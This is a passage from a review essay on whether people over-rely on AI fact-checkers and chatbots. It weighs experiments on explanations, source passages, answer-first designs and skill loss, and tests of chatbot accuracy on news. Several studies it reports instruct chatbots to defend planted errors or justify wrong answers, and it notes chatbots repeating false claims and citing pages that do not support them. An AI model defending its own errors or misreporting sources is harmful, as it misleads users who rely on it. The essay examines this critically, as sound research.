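The warnings also make it impossible to say how much of the increase came from the information about publishers. Interviews with 28 dashboard users produced 18 comments that the pop-ups had encouraged critical thinking, compared with 10 about the source and bias indicators. Five of the 28 users said the tool had made them more suspicious of all news.

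People with the dashboard rated false articles less credible than people without it did (2.68 against 2.95 on a five-point scale), while both groups gave true articles about 3.2. Warnings on the false articles alone could have produced this apparent improvement in discernment. Some of the labels were also questionable. The researchers labeled a satirical article true, and they labeled a CBS News report false even though officials confirmed its claim that a substance found in the White House was cocaine.

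Khatiwada and colleagues write in their abstract that the tool improved people's ability to identify false information. They later explain that they measured how well people thought they could judge news, and had no objective test of accuracy. So the recordings are better evidence that the tool changed people's behaviour than that it made their judgements more accurate.

### Automated background checks

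If users won't investigate publishers, an AI could do it for them. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) proposes short reports on who owns a publisher, how it makes money, what its known biases are and whether it has failed fact-checks. Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 human-written reports from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website, to use as models.

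His system runs seven fixed searches about a publisher and takes up to 30 results from each. A second AI model pulls out the answers to preset questions, such as who owns the site, and a language model adds them to the report one at a time. The best version, built on GPT-3.5, recovered only 26% of the facts in the human reports and contradicted 6% of them. Current models would probably do much better.

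Eleven language technology researchers answered questions using two web pages that disagreed, with or without reports on the publishers' backgrounds. They rated the difficulty of deciding which page to trust at 1.95 with the reports and 2.88 without them, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). Without a report, some looked up the publisher themselves, as professional fact-checkers would. Schlichtkrull didn't measure whether people chose the more reliable page, so the reports may not have improved their decisions.

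Background checks on publishers may also help users who never read them, because a fact-checker that weighs publishers well can give a better verdict. In a second test, GPT-4 answered questions from a single web page, with or without a background check on its publisher. The same researchers preferred the answers written with the check 165 times and those written without it 26 times, with 29 ties.

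Schlichtkrull accepts that a publisher's reputation is one more verdict to defer to. He writes that "it's turtles all the way down", because each background check would need its own background check. In his example, the AI's report on the health site Natural News says that the site makes its money mainly from selling health supplements, while the human report says advertising. A reader who wants to know which is right still has to investigate.

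A rating can also make a verdict look better supported than it is. In the simplified Ebola example, the three gossip sites add 0.6 and the newspaper subtracts its reputation, so the verdict leans towards false only if that reputation is above 0.6. A user who sees "false" beside a newspaper rated 0.9 may feel that the rating confirms the verdict. But the tool already used that rating to reach the verdict, so the user would be counting the same evidence twice.

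Reputations are still useful, partly because a user who has looked into a publisher once can apply what they learned to many claims. A report that gives reasons is also easier to question than a bare score of 0.9, which a user can only accept or reject. If a report says that a health site sells supplements, the user can check this and decide that it matters a lot for a story about vitamins but much less for one about an election.

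## Which designs lead people to check the evidence?

People catch more mistakes when they read passages from the sources than when they read an AI's explanation of those sources, but reading the passages takes longer. Getting people to look at more evidence doesn't always help. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, more people opened every document when the explanation was left out, but they accepted about as many wrong verdicts as they did with it.

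A design therefore has to get people to look at the evidence more and accept fewer wrong verdicts, but few experiments measure both. It also matters whether people still accept correct verdicts.

### Passages or an explanation

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 online workers judge 20 claims each. Other workers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, not news stories, and had tried to make them hard to judge. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

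The researchers split participants into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on those paragraphs. The fourth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth saw the verdict, the single explanation and the paragraphs. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict for 78% of the claims.

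| What people saw | Their accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Their accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Verdict, explanation and paragraphs | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people who read ChatGPT's explanation were about as accurate as people who read the paragraphs (74% versus 73%) and took less time per claim (1.0 minute versus 2.5). But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim.

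Which of the two is better depends on how often the AI is right. Based on the table, they lead to equally accurate judgements if the AI is right about 70% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, judgements are about five points more accurate with the explanation, assuming people rely on it to the same extent. Even then, people who read the explanation would still miss most of the AI's mistakes.

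The group that read only the paragraphs never saw a verdict, so its 54% doesn't show how well people resist a wrong one. The group that saw both the paragraphs and ChatGPT's explanation is closer to the users of a real fact-checker. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, and most said they based their judgements on the paragraphs, but they were right on only 43% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. Si and colleagues write in their introduction that adding the paragraphs significantly reduced over-reliance, but in their results section they report no significant difference between this 43% and the 35% for people who saw only the explanation. With 16 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of that size.

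Showing users arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance, but it also made them less accurate where the single explanation was right. They had to choose between two arguments, and ChatGPT could write a convincing one for a false claim. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins. ChatGPT wrote that Wikipedia ranked him third when arguing for the claim, and fifth, which is correct, when arguing against it. A user who sees only the two arguments can't tell which one misreports the source.

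People who rejected a wrong explanation often did so because it contradicted itself, which was the reason in 41% of such cases in the group that saw only the verdict and explanation. In one case, ChatGPT labeled as false a claim about where a man died and was buried, then listed facts that supported the claim. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so users who don't read the source may have fewer clues that an explanation is wrong.

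Lim and Perrault (2023), in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking*, showed 180 people 12 political news stories, each correctly labelled true or false. One group saw only the labels, while each of five other groups also saw one kind of explanation. Three kinds were charts of how much each word in the story contributed to the system's verdict. The other two were comments from social media and excerpts from news articles.

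Only one of the five explanations, a word chart, clearly increased agreement with the labels, from an average of 3.24 to 3.49 on a four-point scale. The news excerpts averaged 3.31, not clearly different from the label alone. No explanation changed how willing people were to share the stories. Lim and Perrault call the benefits modest.

The chart that increased agreement contained no evidence from outside the story, so people who agreed more had learned nothing new about whether it was true. The extra agreement looks like a benefit because all the labels were correct, but the same chart might have increased over-reliance if a label had been wrong.

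### A whole document, a few paragraphs or AI support

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three ways to help people check an AI's answers. The 162 participants marked each answer correct or incorrect. The answers were details that the AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found, rather than news claims. The researchers fixed the share of the AI's correct answers at 70%.

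One group could open the whole article. Another could open the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer. The third could open a language model's explanation of whether the article supported the answer.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
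| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The estimates in the last two rows come from the two rows above them, by solving two equations with two unknowns. The share of answers accepted is 0.7 times the share of right answers accepted plus 0.3 times the share of wrong answers accepted. Accuracy is 0.7 times the share of right answers accepted plus 0.3 times the share of wrong answers rejected.

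Overall accuracy differed by only five points, and chance could explain that difference. But people with the AI explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the whole article. They made up for most of this by accepting nearly all the right ones. They also rated their trust in the AI that had extracted the answers at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for people with the whole article.

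The three paragraphs were a reasonable compromise, although people who read them rejected more correct answers. A few paragraphs may not be enough to check an answer that draws on several parts of an article. For lists and summaries, people given the whole article were the most accurate, though their lead over people given the three paragraphs could be due to chance.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger of AI explanations. Irons and colleagues instructed the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, while telling participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. Despite this instruction, the model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong. An ordinary AI fact-checker isn't instructed to defend mistakes, but when it reaches a wrong verdict, its explanation will usually support that verdict.

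Irons and colleagues excluded responses from participants who seemed not to have used the evidence they had, so the experiment can't show which format makes people more likely to look at it.

### Guiding people through a fact-check

In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to lead people through a fact-check instead of giving them the result. The Althea fact-checker has buttons that let users look up a publisher's record, find existing fact-checks, split the claim into smaller questions, or see the best arguments on each side.

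The researchers recruited 961 people in the US to judge real claims, including recent rumours from Snopes. In the exploratory mode, people chose which buttons to use, and Althea prompted them to give a provisional judgement after each piece of evidence. In the summary mode, they got a verdict with its supporting evidence and named sources. A self-search group investigated the claims with any websites or tools they liked, and a control group read unrelated news. Ten days later, the researchers tested people again without Althea.

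| | Exploratory | Summary | Self-search | Unrelated news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy straight afterwards | 83.5% | 84.0% | 73.2% | 59.1% |
| Confidence straight afterwards (1 to 5) | 4.38 | 4.43 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Accuracy on the same claims, ten days later | 58.3% | 57.5% | | 49.3% |
| Accuracy on new claims, ten days later | 58.7% | 60.8% | 77.1% | 61.4% |
| Confidence ten days later (1 to 5) | 3.77 | 3.73 | 4.30 | 3.85 |

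The exploratory mode led people to check more but did not make them more accurate. Its users tried an average of 4.0 of the five kinds of checking that the researchers counted, compared with 3.1 in the summary mode, and made about twice as many checks per claim. Sliders and the source-quality dashboard also got people more involved with the evidence but did not clearly improve their judgements.

The extra checking might have helped on claims that Althea got wrong, but Churina and colleagues don't report those separately. There may have been few such errors, since professional fact-checkers had already judged nearly all the claims and Althea could look up their verdicts. The paper also describes the exploratory mode as giving no verdict, but later says that its users received one after reviewing the evidence.

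Ten days later, people who had used Althea in either mode judged new claims no better than people who had read unrelated news. They were still eight or nine points ahead on the claims they had already checked.

The self-search group did much better on new claims, so searching for evidence may be good practice. But the researchers recruited this group later than the others, and only 46% of it came back for the second test, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. The people who came back may have been better at judging claims to begin with. Churina and colleagues say the group stays ahead even under pessimistic assumptions about the people who dropped out.

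Searching alone was also less popular. People rated the self-search group's second session 3.5 out of 5 on average, while every other set of sessions averaged at least 4.4. However, one of the eight interviewees said that Althea's full process took much longer than using Google.

### Friendly chatbots and verification buttons

A chatbot's tone affects how much people trust it. In an experiment reported in Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, 477 people tried an AI health assistant that gave them false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. They trusted the assistant more when it was more conversational. The researchers' explanation is that a conversational style makes people think less about what machines are bad at.

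Liao and Sundar also tested ways to prompt checking. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, which some had to click and others could ignore. The rest had neither the icon nor the button. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that nearly half of the people with the optional button used it.

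Only people who clicked a button trusted the assistant less; the icon alone didn't reduce trust. Those who clicked the optional button may have done so because they already had doubts. A compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone has to click it.

Every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The button might also make people doubt true answers, which this experiment couldn't detect. People used the optional button far more than they use most links in chatbot answers, perhaps because it offered to check the answer for them, whereas a link leaves them to find the relevant passage.

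In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded which pages people visited and what they answered. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, mostly trivia, with a chatbot's answer to each. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. For some participants the chatbot was neutral, and for others it used emojis and began with "Amazing question!" Everyone had a button that opened a Google search for the question.

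Neither the chatbot's tone nor whether its answer was right clearly affected whether people visited other pages. Instead, this varied by person, with 82 of the 199 participants visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere.

The chatbot's own links led to only 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited. The search button probably drew people away from those links, but counting only clicks on them would have missed nearly all of this checking. The rates at which people opened links in other experiments may therefore understate how often they checked an answer, at least where participants were free to search.

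Yazan and colleagues found that a friendlier chatbot roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer, and concluded that warmth increases over-reliance. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, and narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may just make people more likely to agree, whether the chatbot is right or wrong.

### Answering before seeing the verdict

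A tool can also hold back its verdict until the user has given an answer. Someone checking the Ebola claim would have to say whether they believed it before the tool showed "false". The idea is that people who see a verdict first tend to start from it and look for reasons to accept it, and that committing to an answer beforehand gives them a reason to ask why the verdict is different.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea with photographs of meals. Their 199 participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

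The researchers compared three designs with two ordinary ones that showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In one of the three, people answered first, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their answer. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with the other three designs. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% for people who had no AI.

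Across all the questions, however, people did about equally well with both kinds of design (56% and 57%), so those using the slower designs must have done a little worse on the questions the AI got right. The three slower designs also didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a button or a delay.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The dislike was fairly mild. People found the slower designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their average rating for wanting to use the system often was only slightly lower (3.62 against 3.78), a difference that could be due to chance. Those who liked or trusted a system more did worse when the AI was wrong.

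The slower designs may also help some people more than others. On the full task of finding and replacing the ingredient, people who enjoy mental effort improved from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Others improved from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. The two groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient alone.

In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people wrote replies based on a document, and some had to write their own version before seeing the AI's. Those who wrote first used less of the AI's text than those who saw it immediately, but the researchers concluded that the design didn't have the benefit found in earlier studies.

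The closest test of answering first on news claims is Althea's exploratory mode, which asks users for provisional judgements. Users were as accurate with this mode as with the summary mode, but the two modes differed in several other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of answering first.

In some experiments on news, researchers ask people to answer before seeing the verdict, but only to measure how far the verdict moves them. In one such experiment, by He and colleagues, wrong verdicts still shifted people's trust in the headlines, so answering first doesn't fully protect people. To find out whether it helps, researchers would need to compare these people with others who saw the verdict before answering.

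### The designs compared

Each row compares a design with the alternative tested in the same experiment. An empty cell means the researchers did not measure that outcome for that comparison.

| Design | Effect on checking | Effect on wrong verdicts | Cost in time or satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without an explanation, instead of with one (Warren and colleagues) | 83% of people opened every document, against 57% | No clear change | |
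| Passages alone, instead of a verdict with an explanation (Si and colleagues) | | People were right on 54% of the claims the AI got wrong, against 35% | 1.5 minutes more per claim |
| Passages added to a verdict and explanation (Si and colleagues) | Most people based their judgements on the passages | 43% right, against 35%; could be chance | 1.7 minutes more per claim |
| Word chart added to a correct label (Lim and Perrault) | | | Some people found it confusing |
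| Three paragraphs, instead of an AI explanation (Irons and colleagues) | | People accepted about 19% of wrong answers, against 60% | About 8 seconds more per answer |
| Guided exploration, instead of a summary (Churina and colleagues) | 4.0 kinds of checking, against 3.1 | | No clear difference in workload |
| Warm tone, instead of a neutral one (Yazan and colleagues) | No clear change | More agreement with wrong answers | |
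| Warning icon, instead of none (Liao and Sundar) | | No drop in trust | |
| Optional verification button, instead of none (Liao and Sundar) | Nearly half used it | Less trust in false answers among people who clicked | |
| Answering first, asking for the suggestion or waiting, instead of seeing it at once (Buçinca and colleagues) | | People followed 48% of wrong suggestions, against 64% | People found the designs more complex; one added a 30-second wait |

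## Do users still form their own judgement, during and after use?

While using an AI fact-checker, many people treat its verdict as a first opinion and make the final decision themselves, but they still miss many of its errors. Afterwards, they are no better at judging news without it. They may be somewhat worse, though the evidence for this is weaker than press reports suggest.

### Starting with the AI or without it

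In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people check an article about the film industry. They wrote the article from a dataset of 1,724 films and planted six claims in it. Three were accurate, two were misleading, and one could be neither confirmed nor refuted from the data. A panel beside the article offered four tools. Auto Check gave a verdict with a chart and an explanation, and a chatbot answered questions. The other two, a sortable table and a chart builder, used no AI.

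Participants had half an hour and could use the tools in any order. Nine mostly started with the AI and then confirmed its answer by hand. Six mostly checked by hand first and then used the AI. One of these six said that a chart made them 90% confident and Auto Check added the other 10%. Four used both kinds of tool side by side and compared the results. Participants didn't always keep to one approach, and one who had started with the AI stopped using Auto Check after it got a claim wrong.

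Of the 22 people in the study, ten stopped checking once a chart they had made themselves clearly supported or contradicted the claim, and ten stopped when several tools agreed. These counts include six people who did both at different times. Thinh and colleagues call the most common approach, which 13 people used, "AI initiates, human decides".

The participants were unusually well equipped to decide. They were all under 35, most had a lot of experience with charts, and they had the dataset in front of them. Even so, one found making charts "too much of a mental task" and relied on the AI tools instead. Someone checking a rumour usually has no dataset, so they would find it harder to do similar work by hand.

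### Is confirming an answer an independent judgement?

Confirming the AI's answer is an independent judgement only if the person would probably have noticed a wrong one. Thinh and colleagues compared 79 verdicts on the planted claims with their own labels, which gives a partial test:

| Type of claim | Verdicts | Auto Check was right | Participants were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 45 | 44 | 42 |
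| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Impossible to settle from the data | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 79 | 56 (71%) | 60 (76%) |

People did a little better than Auto Check where it performed poorly, so they weren't just copying it. But they misjudged almost half of the misleading claims, and their average confidence across all their verdicts in the study was 6.35 out of 7.

Most of the mistakes on misleading claims involved one sentence, which paired a correct statistic (dramas have the highest average rating) with a wrong conclusion (audiences universally prefer serious storytelling). Someone who checks this with a chart will see dramas at the top and may take that as confirmation of the whole sentence, even though the chart tests only the statistic.

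The same chart could mislead someone who had never seen the AI's verdict, so shared mistakes don't prove that people deferred to the AI. To tell deference from independent error, we would need to know how often people made the same mistake as the AI on the same claim, and whether those who started by hand made fewer of these mistakes. The paper doesn't report either. Starting by hand gives people their own answer to compare with the AI's, as do designs that ask for a judgement before showing the verdict.

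Agreement between tools can also be weaker evidence than it looks, because the tools may make the same mistakes. Auto Check and the chatbot both ran on GPT-4.1. Suppose two tools are each wrong on 30% of claims. Both will be wrong on only 9% if their mistakes are unrelated, but on 30% if they always fail on the same claims, in which case the second tool adds nothing. A chart of the data is a better second opinion than another answer from the same model, as long as the chart tests the doubtful part of the claim.

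### Questioning an answer and then adopting it

Some people suspect that an answer is wrong, question it, and end up accepting it anyway. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who worked with a chatbot that the researchers had seeded with errors and instructed to defend them. Participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. None of the tasks involved checking news.

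In the ranking task, nine people paused for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chatbot's window. The researchers interpret this as hesitation before a follow-up question, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" The pattern appeared among people who relied heavily on the chatbot but never among those who relied on it little. One participant said they discussed a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me".

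These people doubted the answer, but they raised their doubts with the same system that had given it. The user who asked Grok whether the CDC was a reliable source did the same. Checking a second source would have been a better test, and participants in the experiment had a search engine on their screen.

Nine people is a small group. The researchers scored over-reliance for the whole ranking, so it's unclear from the logs whether each person gave in on the item they had questioned. Participants also had only 15 minutes per ranking. A chatbot without instructions to defend its errors might have corrected some of them when challenged.

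Some people who relied less on the chatbot asked it for facts but did the ranking themselves. One asked about conditions on the moon and how each item could be used. A user could check a news claim the same way, by asking who has reported it and on what evidence rather than whether it is true. The study can't show that this would prevent mistakes, because participants chose their own approach, and those who worked more independently may have known more to begin with.

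### A month of judging news with a chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) is the most widely reported study of what happens after use. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people from the US and UK judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake. The fake items were AI-generated.

In each session, people first judged four items alone. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, for up to nine rounds per item, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items without the chatbot. The chatbot searched the web for evidence, tried to change people's minds if they were wrong, and supported their judgement if they were right. The researchers had removed the six items the chatbot got wrong in testing, so participants had little reason to learn to distrust it.

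Participants' accuracy was 21.3 percentage points higher when they used the chatbot than before they used it. But over the month, their accuracy on the new items at the end of a session fell by 15.3 points from the first session to the last. That is about 0.6 more mistakes for one person judging four items.

Almost all of the decline was in accuracy on fake items, which fell by about 13 points from each session to the next. Accuracy on real items fell by 1.5 points per session, which could be chance. On these tests, people had become worse at telling real from fake. If they had only become more willing to believe everything, their accuracy on real items would have risen.

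### Lost skill or a slump after each session?

People's accuracy at the start of each session fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the drop was not statistically significant. Judgements made at the start are a better test of lasting skill than those made at the end, because people had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks before the second and third sessions. If they had lost a general ability to spot fake news, they should have done worse at the start of a session as well as at the end.

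Unaided accuracy fell by 15.3 points between the end of the first session, when people had already used the chatbot, and the end of the last. Press accounts mostly missed that people had already used the chatbot by the first measurement. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reported a 15-point fall "compared to before the study started", and Conner-Simons wrote in *Your brain on AI* that people became 15% worse without AI than they were before. The team's own summary, MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, more carefully says that unaided performance didn't improve, and that the decline was in performance immediately after using the AI.

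People may have lost some skill even though the start-of-session change was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. A rough calculation suggests that chance could explain the difference between the two declines (15.3 and 6.8 points). So the data are consistent with either a moderate loss of skill or a slump that only follows a session with the chatbot.

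People's performance could plausibly drop once they lose access to an AI assistant. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people answered reading comprehension questions with or without an AI assistant, which the researchers then removed without warning. On the next three questions, those who had used the AI got 76% right, compared with 89% for a control group without it. They also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% in the control group, so giving up could account for about half of the gap. The researchers tested people only immediately afterwards and don't know how long the effect lasts.

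Rani and colleagues' participants may have put in less effort in the same way after talking to the chatbot. They may also just have been tired, since a session took about 40 minutes and involved long conversations. But the team's earlier study, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), found neither a lasting gain nor a slump after a single session. Its 80 participants improved from about 60% accuracy to 90% when they discussed items with a chatbot, then returned to about 60% on four new items without it. Any slump must therefore grow with repeated use or depend on something that differed between the studies.

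### How strong is the evidence from the month-long study?

The biggest weakness of the month-long study is that it had no comparison group. People who judged fake news for a month without a chatbot might also have got worse, for example because they were bored by the third session. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't tell why accuracy fell.

The choice of items is another possible explanation. The researchers spread only 49 items across the three sessions. If the last session happened to contain some especially convincing fakes, accuracy would have dropped without any change in people's skill. The main statistical model allows for differences between people but not between items.

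Dropout is less of a concern, because the analysis compares the same 67 people at each point, so the decline can't come from a change in who was in the sample. The researchers recruited 105 people, of whom 28 left early and 10 failed attention checks. Those who remained may be unusually patient or interested, so the results may not apply to everyone.

It is unclear from the participants' own accounts whether they had become dependent on the chatbot. The researchers classed 14 of them as "Dependency Developers", who went from relying on themselves to accepting the chatbot's guidance, and eight as "Growing Skeptics", who became more critical of it. But the paper quotes the same person, describing themselves as "fairly passive", as an example of both groups. Another 18 came to feel that the chatbot was teaching them. MIT News reported that they felt this even as their performance declined, but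 the decline is an average for all 67 participants, and the paper gives no separate figure for these 18.

### Chatbots that ask and chatbots that tell

The chatbot's style may affect how much people learn. Rani and colleagues used a language model to label what the chatbot did in each conversation, such as asking a guiding question or giving away the answer at the start. Guiding questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy on fake items during the conversation (−0.18) but higher accuracy on new fake items afterwards (0.29). Danry told MIT News that AIs that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" are better at getting people to learn.

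These correlations may arise because people's accuracy affected what the chatbot said, rather than the reverse. Guiding questions were even more strongly correlated with accuracy before the conversation (0.46), which the conversation can't have improved. This could be because the chatbot was instructed to persuade people who were wrong, so it had more reason to give them the answer and more room to ask questions of people who were already right. The counts in the paper also imply that the correlations are based on only 48 cases. With so many conversational moves to test, some correlations of this size would appear by chance.

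In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that asks people about a news image, its caption and its source in five steps before giving a verdict. They randomly assigned people in the US, India and Singapore to use this chatbot, see links, read a written explanation, or get no fact-check. The main analysis covers about 2,200 people.

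Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group scored about 0.07 points higher than the control group on a five-point accuracy scale, a very small gain. A week later, when nobody had help, the chatbot group had lost 0.10 points relative to the control group, a change that could be due to chance. This left it about 0.03 points behind, though the figure is approximate because the samples differ slightly. Most of the decline seems to be the original gain wearing off.

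Jaidka and colleagues see stronger signs of harm in India, where people who had used the chatbot also did worse on claims it had never discussed. But their clearest result for India measures the decline against a baseline of each person's score on a single false item. In a separate test on later items, the US result pointed towards a benefit. I am therefore cautious about reading the Indian result as a loss of skill.

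 The pooled analysis found no clear difference between the three countries.

The ten-day follow-up of Althea, which also had a control group, likewise found no clear loss on new claims.

### What a longer study would have to show

To show that AI fact-checkers erode people's skill at judging news, researchers would have to randomly assign people to judge the same news for several months with or without one. Both groups would take unaided tests at the start and again later, with nobody tested right after using the AI. Each test item would need to appear equally often in the early and late tests, so that a few hard-to-spot fakes in the late tests couldn't be mistaken for a decline in skill.

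A larger fall in discernment among the AI users than in the control group would be evidence of lost skill. The loss would be temporary if the gap closed after a day or two without the AI, and more lasting if the gap was still there weeks later. The tests would also have to measure accuracy, which the study of the browser dashboard didn't do.

Such a study would need many more people. With four items per test, researchers would need roughly 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 6.8-point drop caused by AI use, assuming answers vary as much as they did in the month-long study. Tests with more items would reduce that number.

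Keeping the control group away from AI for months would be difficult because AI summaries are now common in search results. Researchers might have to compare heavy use with light use instead, which would make any effect smaller and harder to detect.

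## When is accepting a verdict unread reasonable, and when is it over-reliance?

Accepting a verdict without reading the sources is reasonable when little depends on the answer, or when reading them would not make the user more accurate than the system. It is over-reliance when a mistake would have serious consequences and the user would probably catch it by reading the sources. Current systems are accurate enough on ordinary news that accepting many of their verdicts unread is reasonable, but they do worse on breaking news and propaganda.

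Experimenters define over-reliance as accepting a verdict that is wrong. By that definition, someone who trusts a system that is right 99 times out of 100 over-relies on it the one time it is wrong, even though trusting it was sensible. Users have to decide whether to read the sources before they know if the verdict is wrong, so they need to know whether reading is likely to be worth the effort.

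### How accurate are current systems on news claims?

NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR asked chatbots about false stories spread by foreign states (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). Full Fact (2026), a UK fact-checking charity, asked about fake images and false claims circulating online. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the latest joint study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, had journalists grade answers to real audience questions. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* covers a wide range of news topics. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that it has more than 3,100 questions.

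| Test | Systems | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, July 2026 | Two on each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran | About three-quarters of answers debunked the story |
| Full Fact | ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini, 2026 | False claims and fake images circulating online | 39 major errors in five months |
| EBU | Free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, May and June 2025 | 30 questions from news audiences | 20% of answers had a significant accuracy problem |
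| Forum AI | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, 2026 | Politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news | About 30% of answers had a factual error |

None of these results measures how often a chatbot's verdict on an ordinary news claim is right. The stories in NPR's test were all false, so a chatbot that called everything false would have got a perfect score. Half of the questions, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", assumed that the story was true. (Russia had shelled the monastery, and the chatbots all said so.) Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. NPR also counted muddled answers as failures, even if they included some correct information.

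NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a similar figure for a larger group of chatbots. In January 2026, 11 of them repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard sells ratings of news sites, so it has some commercial interest in showing that chatbots need better sources.

Full Fact reports 39 errors but gives no total number of answers, so nobody can calculate an error rate. Many of the errors concern pictures and videos. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini said that an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission was real. Chatbots may be worse at judging pictures than written claims, or Full Fact may just have asked about more pictures.

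In a separate test for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main misinformation on the more sensitive topics. The chatbots did worse on facts that had recently changed and sometimes presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

The EBU's journalists found a significant problem in 45% of 2,709 answers, but many of these were problems with sources or missing context. The 20% with a significant accuracy problem is closer to a rate of wrong verdicts. The systems tested are the oldest in the table and probably no longer representative. The BBC found significant problems in 51% of answers in its first test, but in only 37% in its part of this later study.

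Forum AI counted any factual error, even one that might not affect the verdict, such as a wrong date. The error rates it found ranged from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok, so the choice of chatbot seems to matter a lot. AI judges graded the answers and agreed with a consensus of human experts 86% of the time.

The chatbots that He and colleagues built labelled 80% to 91% of political headlines correctly, and that range is probably the best guide to accuracy on ordinary news claims. An accuracy of 90% is therefore plausible but somewhat optimistic. For false stories that people are spreading, 75% is more realistic.

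### Do the cited pages support the answer?

Even a correct verdict can come with claims that its sources don't support, and a user who reads only the answer can't tell. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 of Google's AI summaries in March and April 2026. They split these into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages its summary cited.

The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0% of claims, no cited page mentioned the claim; for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it; and for 1.4%, the cited pages conflicted. Xu and colleagues couldn't check links to social media and video sites. If those links supported every disputed claim in the summaries that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

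A low error rate per claim can still leave errors in most answers. The typical summary contained 12 claims, and only 42% of summaries had support for every claim. But an unsupported claim may still be true, and it may have little to do with the user's question.

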